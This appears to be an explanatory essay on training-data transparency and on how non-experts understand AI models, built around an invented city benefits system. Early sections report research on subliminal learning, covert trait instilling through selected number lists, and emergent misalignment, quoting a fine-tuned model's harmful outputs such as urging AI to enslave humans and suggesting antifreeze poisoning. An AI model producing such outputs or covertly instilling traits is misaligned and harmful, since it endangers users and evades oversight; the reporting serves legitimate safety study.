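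Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated this with the model Qwen3-VL-8B and 100,000 lists from each teacher. Asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, while the students named one in 42%. Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats still named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, so they had picked up the subject of cats but mostly not the teacher's attitude. This varied with the trait, though. Students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson called it their favourite in only 3% of answers, against 65% for students of a teacher that loved it.

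Even someone who knew exactly how the lists were made could easily guess the wrong result. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models 30 different favourites in each of 30 set-ups. In 75.3% of these 900 cases, the student model's probability of naming some other favourite rose by a larger factor than its probability of naming the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that prefers emerald can raise the student's probability of naming green by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald.

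In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to the teacher model acts much like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal numbers. That shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which digits it tends to produce. A student model that learns to imitate those digits picks up a similar shift, so it also tends to talk about cats.

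An invented model with one adjustable number, s, illustrates how this works. The model names a cat with probability 1/(1 + e^(2.4 − 2s)) and writes a 7 as its next digit with probability 1/(1 + e^(2.2 − 0.2s)). With s at 0, it names a cat 8% of the time and 10% of its digits are 7s. Telling the teacher to love cats in effect sets s to 1, which raises cats to 40% and 7s to 12%. To match the teacher's lists, a student trained on them has to produce more 7s. It can only do that by moving s towards 1, so it ends up naming cats as often as the teacher does. A person reading the lists could at most notice a few extra 7s.

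According to Blank and colleagues, the effect generally fails between models because the shift towards cats would favour different digits in a different model. The effect also seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Perhaps a student that can change all its parameters can learn the extra 7s without changing anything related to cats. The surrounding text also mattered. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as during training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

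So there is little reason to think that ordinary data sets are full of hidden animal preferences. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a training set made up of harmless examples must itself be harmless. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo (2026), produces a similar effect without a teacher model. They took lists of truly random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model towards naming, for example, elephants as its favourite animal, and left out those that pushed the other way. Training on the remaining numbers changed the model's reported favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with a different random start or order of examples. A number's effect therefore depended on the model and the training run as well as the number, so someone who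 had only the lists could not have worked it out.

Software can find some of what readers miss. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the hidden instruction behind number lists from teacher models that had been told to love one of four animals. Their method, SALVE, searches for an internal input that makes a model likely to produce the lists, has the model put that input into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For comparison, they had GPT-5.4-mini propose instructions after seeing examples from the lists and the scores of earlier proposals. It never named the animal, and one of its proposals described the teacher as a strict solver of number puzzles.

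SALVE also recovered the animal from some lists that had not changed the student's preferences, so the data contained a trait that the student hadn't learned. An auditor who wants to know what a model learned would do better to examine the model than its training data. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's parameters before and after training and listed the words that the change made more likely. These words identified the trait of nearly every student.

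### Bad code and bad advice

The examples in subliminal learning look meaningless, but Jan Betley, of the AI safety non-profit Truthful AI, and colleagues used examples with an obvious meaning and got a result that Betley called "a totally accidental finding". They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaws.

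The model learned to write insecure code and did so over 80% of the time. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the published paper, reports that it also gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. It also suggested to someone who was tired of her husband that she feed him muffins with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

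The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, and on a larger set it was 5.9%. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain points out that misaligned answers were more likely when the question was formatted like the training examples, such as in a code template. The expert also notes that the rate reached about 50% in some newer models, and that none of these results describe how an assistant behaves by default.

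Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same effect with data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on any of these sets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to an internal pattern they call a toxic persona, which the model seems to acquire in its original training and which fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens.

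They also found that after training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully. Diluting the bad examples from the start may also help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on three kinds of bad advice, each mixed equally with ordinary conversations, and only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned. Human-written text also seems to cause misalignment less readily than text written by language models. In OpenAI's tests, human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

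*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. As with the random numbers, part of the explanation lies outside the training examples.

Suppose the invented city fine-tunes a language model on 6,000 old letters, and the officials who wrote them often misquoted the deadline for appeals. The welfare adviser would spot the error quickly and could tell the city to leave those letters out, much as a programmer could have rejected the insecure code. But nobody could tell from the letters how a model trained on them would answer a question about housing or a sick child. Judging by the results with human text, the effect would probably not be dramatic, but the city would have to test the trained model to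 find out.

The district model is simple enough that an engineer could retrain it on the 600 checked claims alone and see the weight for Northside fall to zero. With a large network, it remains unclear how the data shaped the parameters, even to a reader who has every training example (training-opacity).

### Writing down where the data came from

The missing context about the districts is fairly easy to supply. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about why and how someone created the data set, what it contains, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Anik and Bunt (2021) explain in *Data-Centric Explanations* that Gebru and colleagues wrote these questions mainly for developers who might use the data.

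A good datasheet for the city would state that inspectors checked 500 claims in one district and 100 in the other, and that a 0 can mean either "correct" or "unchecked". The adviser could then see the problem without opening any records. But whoever writes the datasheet has to know about the inspections and think them worth mentioning, and the person who exported the table from the database might know neither the schedule nor the inspectors. Auditors keep finding unreported material in published training sets, which shows how much builders overlook even when they mean to be open.

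A datasheet is less useful for anticipating unexpected effects of training. It could record that the number lists came from a model instructed to love cats, which would be a valuable clue, but no one could have learned from it that a teacher model that prefers emerald might do more to increase a student model's preference for green.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Some tools start with text the model has written. OLMoTrace (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of a language model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. It takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of machine learning, so a claimant could use it to see whether a sentence about appeal deadlines appears on a government page or in an old forum post. The institute can offer this for its own OLMo models because it publishes their training data.

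An exact match shows that a document in the training set contains the same words. It doesn't show that the model wrote the sentence because of that document, since thousands of others may state the same facts in different words. Searching for matches also fails when a model picks up a trait indirectly, as a search for "cat" in the lists of numbers would find nothing.

The most direct way to test whether certain documents caused an answer is to remove them, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. An engineer can do that with the benefit model in seconds, but retraining a large language model for every question would take far too much computation. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts, and Vetter and colleagues tested one. They identified internal patterns that cause emergent misalignment, then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated those patterns.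 The top documents looked like plausible causes, with recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, but fine-tuning models on them did not reliably make the models misaligned.

They did change when the researchers had a language model rewrite the same content as questions and answers, so the form of the text, or something about machine-written phrasing, evidently mattered as well as the subject. Fine-tuning a model on a text also differs from including it among trillions of others early in training, so the documents may still have had some effect. But a non-expert who saw that list of villains would very likely take it for a full explanation.

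### What the law requires companies to publish

Two laws have begun to reduce the secrecy. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, they name large public data sets and the most heavily used websites, and describe the rest more generally. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, whether the data include personal information, and how the developer cleaned or modified them.

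A publisher could use such a summary to find out whether a company had copied its website. It would help the adviser less, because an entry such as "municipal benefit records, two districts" would be accurate but would leave out the inspections. California's question about data cleaning might prompt somebody to mention the unchecked claims. In any case, neither duty would apply to the city's scoring model, which is neither general-purpose nor generative, so the adviser would have to rely on other rules or on the council's goodwill.

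It is also too early to judge the European duty by the transparency index's low scores for training data. The index came out in December 2025, four months after the duty began, when providers of older models still had well over a year to comply.

### Twenty-seven readers

Anik and Bunt studied whether people without expertise would benefit if developers described their training data. They took the questions from datasheets and rewrote them for ordinary users. Their explanations had five sections: how the data was collected, whom it covered, its suitable uses, its problems, and general facts. Users could open whichever questions interested them. Anik and Bunt tried an early version on 17 people, then showed the final one to 27 others.

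Nine of the 27 participants counted as experts, meaning they had some experience of machine learning, such as a single course. Eight had a background in computing or engineering but none in machine learning, and ten had neither. Each participant read explanations for four imaginary systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applications and identified speakers by voice. The explanations for bail and facial expressions contained warning signs such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and known problems. The data for the other two looked fairly balanced.

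Participants rated the systems with balanced data as more trustworthy and fairer than those with red flags. The median trust score was 31 versus 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, and the median fairness score was 22.5 versus 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. In interviews, 21 of the 27 participants said that the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. The other six found them insufficient, and the three experts among them wanted to know which factors drove the decisions. Four of the nine experts thought that people without their training would struggle with the explanations. None of the 18 non-experts shared that worry, and nearly everyone called the explanations easy to understand.

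Every participant judged both balanced and flawed data, so even a study of this size can support a comparison between the two quite well. A difference in trust that large would arise by luck about 3 times in 10,000. The study provides much weaker evidence about expertise. Anik and Bunt found no significant differences between the three expertise groups, but with eight to ten people in each, a sizeable difference could easily go undetected. The median trust score was 31.5 for experts, 28 for beginners and 26.75 for the group in between, but 27 people are too few to show whether that gap is real.

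The participants were also mostly young and educated, and Anik and Bunt had recruited them online and through acquaintances. No participant's own bail or university place depended on the systems. The study had no comparison group that went without explanations. More importantly, it asked people how they felt but didn't test whether they had understood what they read. Five participants said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed, which ought to worry anyone who hopes disclosure will make people more critical. Anik and Bunt acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies of real systems that observe what people do.

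Two-thirds of the participants named the demographics as the most influential part of the explanation, and several praised the bar charts for exposing bias at a glance. For the invented city, that chart would look balanced, with 1,000 people from Northside and 1,000 from Southside. The fault would appear in the section on collection, under a question about how the city had labelled the claims, but only if the person who answered it mentioned the inspectors.

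## What non-experts understand after an explanation

Nearly everyone in Anik and Bunt's study said the explanations of training data were easy to understand, but the study didn't test whether they had understood them. Testing this requires a definition of what it means to understand a model. The most practical definition is based on what a person can do after an explanation, such as predict the model's output for a new case, say what change would have led to a different output, spot an error, or judge whether the system suits its purpose. A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

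### One applicant, four tests

Suppose an applicant has two house moves, no tenancy agreement in the file and an income gap of 200 euros. Under the city's points system (6 for a move, 8 for a missing document, 3 per hundred euros, review from 24), that makes 26 points. The city's letter says only that there would have been no review if the tenancy agreement had arrived. The applicant now knows what would have changed the result. They still can't predict what will happen to a neighbour with no moves, two missing documents and a 200-euro gap. (The neighbour has 22 points and escapes review, despite having more documents missing.)

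With the full points table, the applicant could make that prediction but might still miss an error. Suppose the city renumbered the applicant's street last year and the population register recorded the new number as a house move. The applicant has moved only once and should have 20 points, but correctly adding up the figures in the file gives 26, the same total the city got. An applicant who remembers where they have lived could notice the mistake immediately, even if they are bad at arithmetic.

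Judging whether the system suits its purpose takes knowledge that isn't in the table. For example, a caseworker might know that the local housing association takes six weeks to issue a tenancy agreement, so a missing agreement is usually the landlord's fault.

Most experiments test whether people can predict an algorithm's output and how changes would affect it. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts Weld and Bansal's definition, under which people understand an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its action and predict how a change in the situation would alter its output. Ford and Keane tested whether people could spot errors, and found that more typical examples made them faster and more accurate. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes a study closer to the benefits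 office, in which an algorithm scores how employable job-seekers are. Participants predicted scores, explained the algorithm, and judged the fairness of both its decision and that of the employee who could correct it.

In the flat-price experiments, seeing the short formula helped people predict the model's prices but made them worse at correcting a bad one, so the two abilities are worth testing separately.

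### Who counts as a non-expert

The word "non-expert" suggests a scale that runs from novices to experts. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that such scales leave out what people know from experience. They separate the kind of knowledge a person has from the context it belongs to. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply it with tools, and personal knowledge comes from someone's own life and work and is hard to write down. The contexts are machine learning, the data domain (here, benefits) and the milieu, meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the system. In the invented city, the framework might look like this:

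| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using a software library to train a model | Knowing which settings tend to work |
| Benefits | Benefit law | Using the case-management system | Remembering how earlier claims went wrong |
| Milieu | Research on poverty | Everyday use of apps that rank or recommend things | Knowing how people in Southside react to a letter from the council |

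A data scientist may have everything in the top row and nothing in the middle one, while a caseworker may have the reverse. "Non-expert" has so far meant someone with little in the top row, whatever they have in the other two.

Knowledge of one domain can also help with another. Suresh and colleagues cite research by Cai and colleagues on medical practitioners, who wanted an introduction to AI but already knew from other clinical technology that its output would be imperfect. The practitioners could also list cases on which to test an AI assistant. A caseworker could probably suggest test cases too, based on the most unusual families they have worked with.

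*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser classification, which rates groups of people by their technical and domain knowledge. Developers rate high on technical knowledge and low on domain knowledge, and operators such as doctors and bankers rate the reverse. Auditors rate medium on both, and subjects such as patients and customers rate low on both. A claimant who has filled in the city's forms for ten years knows things about them that an auditor doesn't, though the low rating may be fair if domain knowledge means medicine or benefit law. A designer who relied on the rating might never think to ask claimants what they know.

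### Changing a grade and watching the decision

Cheng and colleagues studied which kinds of explanation help lay people most. Their model used a weighted sum of 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They trained it on 100 invented student profiles that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

They recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention check. About 70% of the remaining 199 reported little or no knowledge of algorithms. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Two groups could browse a fixed set of student profiles with the model's decisions, and two others could change a student's grades or test scores and see how the decision changed. One group in each pair also saw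 a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up.

Everyone then answered 12 questions about the model's behaviour. Even without understanding the model, most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

| What participants saw | Average correct out of 12 |
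|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 |
| Adjustable profile and bar chart | 7.5 |

Judging by the sample questions, guessing would have got between four and five right, so the list of attributes probably taught people almost nothing. The gain from fixed profiles without a chart was also small enough to be due to chance. Being able to change a profile added about two correct answers, and the chart added about one. People who could change profiles took five to seven minutes longer than the control group.

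This is encouraging for anyone who wants to put the city's model on a web page with sliders. But the best group still got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though the model they were asked about was a weighted sum, which is about as simple as models get. People with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one, but Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the explanations worked better for them.

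How well people thought they understood the model did not closely match their scores. The chart improved scores but not confidence, perhaps because it showed people how complicated the model was. Participants who were more familiar with technology felt they understood the model better but did not answer more questions correctly.

Better understanding also didn't make people trust the model more. Some participants objected to any machine making such a decision, and one wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in person. A better explanation can't remove such objections, and it isn't obvious that it should.

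Free exploration also depends on knowing what to look for. *Information That Matters* (2024), which examines what people affected by algorithmic decisions need to know, recommends letting them choose their own questions but warns of blind spots. It proposes giving novices a list of questions showing what kinds of information exist. An applicant who spent an afternoon with the city's sliders would learn exactly how much moving house counts against them, but the sliders would give them no reason to ask where the inspectors had gone.

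### Confidence before and after a test

Most people think they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a machine learning model.

Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest of 100 decision trees. The explanations used Shapley values, a widely used method that takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. The average risk was 32%, and an explanation might show, for example, that having three or more dependants lowered a borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Red shading marked what raised each risk,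 and blue marked what lowered it.

Such an explanation is about one case, and it can mislead people about other cases. For example, the small network that compares the benefit form with the population register sends an application to review if exactly one of the two sources shows a partner. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5. For an applicant who declares a partner missing from the register, the output is 1, and the method attributes 0.25 of the increase over the average to the declaration and 0.25 to the register. For an applicant whose declared partner is also in the register, the output is 0, and the method attributes −0.25 to the declaration. Both explanations are correct, but a person who had seen only the first would expect declaring a partner to raise the second applicant's output too.

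Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 people online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
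| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations at first made the online group feel they understood the model better. By the end, 72% of that group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had right after exploring the explanations. The online group's final rating was also lower than its rating before it saw any explanation.

The participants had good reason to lower their ratings. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The questions were fairly hard. Six of them asked which of five ranges the predicted risk fell in, and the typical answer was only about one range off. So people had learned something, but much less than they had thought. They were also well educated, and everyone in the online group had at least an undergraduate degree.

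Answering the questions did not lower people's confidence, but seeing the results did. Writing an explanation made little difference online. If the city wants its design panel to know how well it understands the model, it should give the panel a few invented applications to score and then show the correct answers. A patient facilitator may also help, since the moderated group did lower its ratings after writing an explanation, and it spent about 10 minutes on the explanations, compared with 4 online.

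### Numbers that look intelligent

People with an AI background also make this kind of mistake. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists and machine-learning engineers use tools designed to make models interpretable. The participants took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

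Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without an AI background read the same explanations. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), a news report on an earlier version of the work, participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet inside a protective dome and depended on food from a remote depot. They judged robots that explained their own movements in different ways. One robot displayed numbers without explaining what they meant.

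People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. Those without one tended to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Lecture slides by Lahaye (2024), in *Explainable AI*, quote one participant who could not understand the robot's output and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". Those with an AI background didn't know what the numbers meant either, but thought they would help them work out what had gone wrong if the robot failed.

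The same could easily happen at a meeting of the city's design panel. If an engineer shows a slide of weights to two decimal places, a tenants' representative may assume that such precise numbers must be well founded. Another engineer may assume they could diagnose any problem from the slide. Neither would have a reason to ask a question, and the chair could mistake their silence for understanding.

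### Explanations written by a language model

Many explanations of models are charts that lay people find hard to read. One remedy is to have a language model describe the chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tried this with 128 people recruited online, using charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once on its own and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They reversed the order in half the design so that it would not decide the result.

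Participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 for the charts alone and 3.96 for the charts with the text. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience with such charts gained the most.

Chromik and colleagues' results are a reason to treat these ratings with some caution. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict an output or find a mistake, so the text may have improved people's understanding or only their confidence. Their statistical analysis links nearly all of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding, but the same participants rated both.

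The texts gave people another reason to trust the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, so the text about circuit boards ended with a statement that such images had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Anyone who read only that statement might still trust a prediction more.

The sample also raises doubts. Almost 90% of participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. That is surprisingly high for members of the public, and some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one of the three checks on attention and honesty, but the researchers had decided in advance to keep them in the main analysis.

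A text like this is also two steps away from the model, because the chart simplifies what the model computes and the language model then interprets the chart. *Information That Matters* points out that generative models can produce wrong information that people new to AI would find very difficult to spot. Mayne and colleagues did measure whether explanations improve predictions, but their readers were other language models. The obvious next experiment would combine Truss and colleagues' texts with Cheng and colleagues' 12 questions, and include a few texts with deliberate mistakes.

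### What a few hours of teaching can do

Another approach is to teach people how machine learning works before they see any particular model. In *What are they not telling me?*, Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025) gave a tutorial designed to take about two hours to 20 volunteers with no practical experience of machine learning. The volunteers were not typical members of the public, since nine had a PhD and two had worked as data scientists. In the tutorial, they sorted iris flowers into species by the size of their petals and sepals, and then built a model that recognised shapes such as circles and triangles from 10,000 examples.

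Thirteen of the 20 participants finished, two had technical problems, and the other five struggled with the concepts. Everyone who answered the question about why developers keep some cases back for testing could explain the reason. Decision trees also seemed natural to most participants, who scored an average of 93% on a question that asked for observations about the trees.

Participants had more trouble with the nearest-neighbour method, despite its reputation for being easy to explain, and their average mark for explaining it was 47%. Seven were unsure whether the method uses a fixed number of the closest past cases, as it does, or every past case within a certain distance. Eight couldn't picture how a random forest works, even after they had understood a single decision tree.

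Some of the misconceptions would matter more on a design panel than the details of any method. Participants thought models were less biased than people, and they expected machine learning to solve hard problems rather than dull, repetitive ones. But they recognised that the choice of features could introduce bias. A panel member who understands this can ask why the city counts house moves, even if they don't understand the nearest-neighbour method.

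*We Are AI* is a free public course that focuses on questions like these (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025). Its five 90-minute sessions require no mathematics or programming, and small groups learn together with a facilitator who doesn't have to be an expert. In the first session, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, and the group discusses whose is best. The answer depends on whether a chef, a café owner or a parent is judging, and what an algorithm should aim for also depends on who is judging. In a later session, participants try out a deliberately discriminatory hiring system for an invented company. In the last session, they discuss a system that estimates the risk to children in possible cases of abuse or neglect, a problem similar to the city's.

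Stoyanovich and colleagues asked two groups of librarians and other professional staff at New York University, one in New York and one in Abu Dhabi, to rate their understanding of AI from 1 to 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 4.1 to 6.3 in New York and from 4.2 to 5.9 in Abu Dhabi. Most participants still called their understanding of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. Only 30 of the 41 participants completed both surveys, and the results are again self-ratings rather than test scores.

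That last result may be less disappointing than it looks. Chromik's participants became more modest when they found out how much they had missed, and the librarians' course lasted only seven and a half hours. Two librarians from the New York group also went on to lead the course for the group in Abu Dhabi, which is somewhat better evidence than the ratings. They had prepared materials to help them, but explaining a subject to 26 colleagues is still harder than rating one's own understanding of it. The study did not test whether such a course helps people judge a real model.

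### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In European law, the leading case on what an explanation should achieve is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had found that she was not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

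The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told her enough, but the firm disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

She went to court again, and the Viennese judges asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert wanted her to have the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

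The Court of Justice held that the claimant has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not meet this requirement, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A firm can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

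That suggestion matches one of the four tests, being able to say what would change the output. It suits the purpose the Court gave for the right, which is to let people state their view and contest a decision. The city's letter about the missing tenancy agreement would probably come close to satisfying it. The letter would not show that the register had counted a new street number as a house move, but the same law gives people a separate right to see the data held about them and check that the data are correct.

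The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described to the woman, the firm has to explain the difference.

The Court was right that a formula alone is a poor explanation for most people, but it can still be useful. The bar chart in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was essentially a picture of the admissions formula, and it helped people answer more questions correctly. A welfare adviser could do even more with the expert's list, since the formula and other people's scores would show how the system treats whole groups. A statement about one missing document is more useful to the applicant but gives the adviser little to examine.

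A firm that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The ruling might not help the applicants in the invented city, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a caseworker examines every application the model flags. It also leaves open how to test whether the people who receive an explanation can understand it. The city could test this fairly cheaply by showing a draft of its letter to twenty claimants and asking each what would have changed the result.

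## Does taking part in design require understanding the model?

Suppose the council gives its design panel a real vote on the benefit model, and one of the engineers objects that the panel can't use it properly. The engineer argues that people can share in a decision only if they understand the options and what each would lead to. In machine learning, the formalism and the data determine both, and people without training can't understand them. On this view, such people can comment on the wording of the review letter but can't share in the decisions that matter.

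The experiments on understanding partly support the engineer, since many people misjudged even a simple weighted sum. But the objection excludes more people than the engineer intends. Specialists can't read the parameters of a large model either, as Lo argues, and they can't always foresee what it will learn from its data. If voting required fully understanding the formalism, the data and their effects, the engineers would often have to abstain too. The engineer could rightly reply that specialists can at least run tests, but a panel can also look at the results if somebody presents them in ordinary words.

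A person can have a vote on a model's design without being able to steer the model toward the results they want. A tenants' representative who cast the deciding vote at random would change the model but help tenants only by luck. The engineer is claiming that people like the representative can't steer the model, even when they have a vote.

### Citizens choose the aims and experts the means

Voters regularly decide they want cleaner rivers without knowing how to build a sewage works. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens choose their society's aims and experts work out the means. In the invented city, the panel would decide how much it matters to recover overpaid money and to leave honest applicants in peace. The engineers would choose the features, the objective and the type of model to suit those priorities. Panel members would have to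 know what they wanted but wouldn't need to understand the mathematics.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in England that gave non-experts a task of roughly this sort. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people chosen to resemble the wider population hear from experts and discuss a policy question before they vote. In February 2019, 18 jurors met in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry, for five days each. The organisers paid each juror £500, and a panel of three outsiders checked the materials for bias.

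The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and judging which offenders might offend again. For each, they chose among three systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The last was more accurate than any expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

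| | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the circumstances. For kidney transplants, they pointed out that a better match is less likely to fail, and one compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors who wanted explanations thought people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and could also use them to find and correct biases. A rejected job applicant can act on an explanation, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment quickly. The jurors could see this difference without knowing how any of the systems worked internally.

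The votes on recruitment are less reliable than those on medicine. Both juries favoured the most accurate system in the stroke and kidney cases, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors divided equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. With juries this small, a council that convened only one could get a result that another would not have given.

The organisers had also fixed the accuracy of each system to create a clear choice, and the figures didn't necessarily match what real systems can do. Rudin would object that a readable model is often just as accurate for data like the city's, so the jurors may not have needed to give up either accuracy or readability. The survey *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also assumes this trade-off. Participants were told that more accurate AI is often less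 explainable, and then used a slider to trade one against the other in five applications. In both studies, participants said what they valued but relied on other people to tell them which options were technically possible.

### An aim hidden in a technical choice

A juror who votes for the most accurate system also needs to know what it is accurate at predicting. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The aim was to help the people who needed the most care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost.

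Suppose, for example, that two patients have equally severe diabetes. One lives near a clinic, goes every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, misses most check-ups and costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second may be in more danger.

One study compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that provided extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

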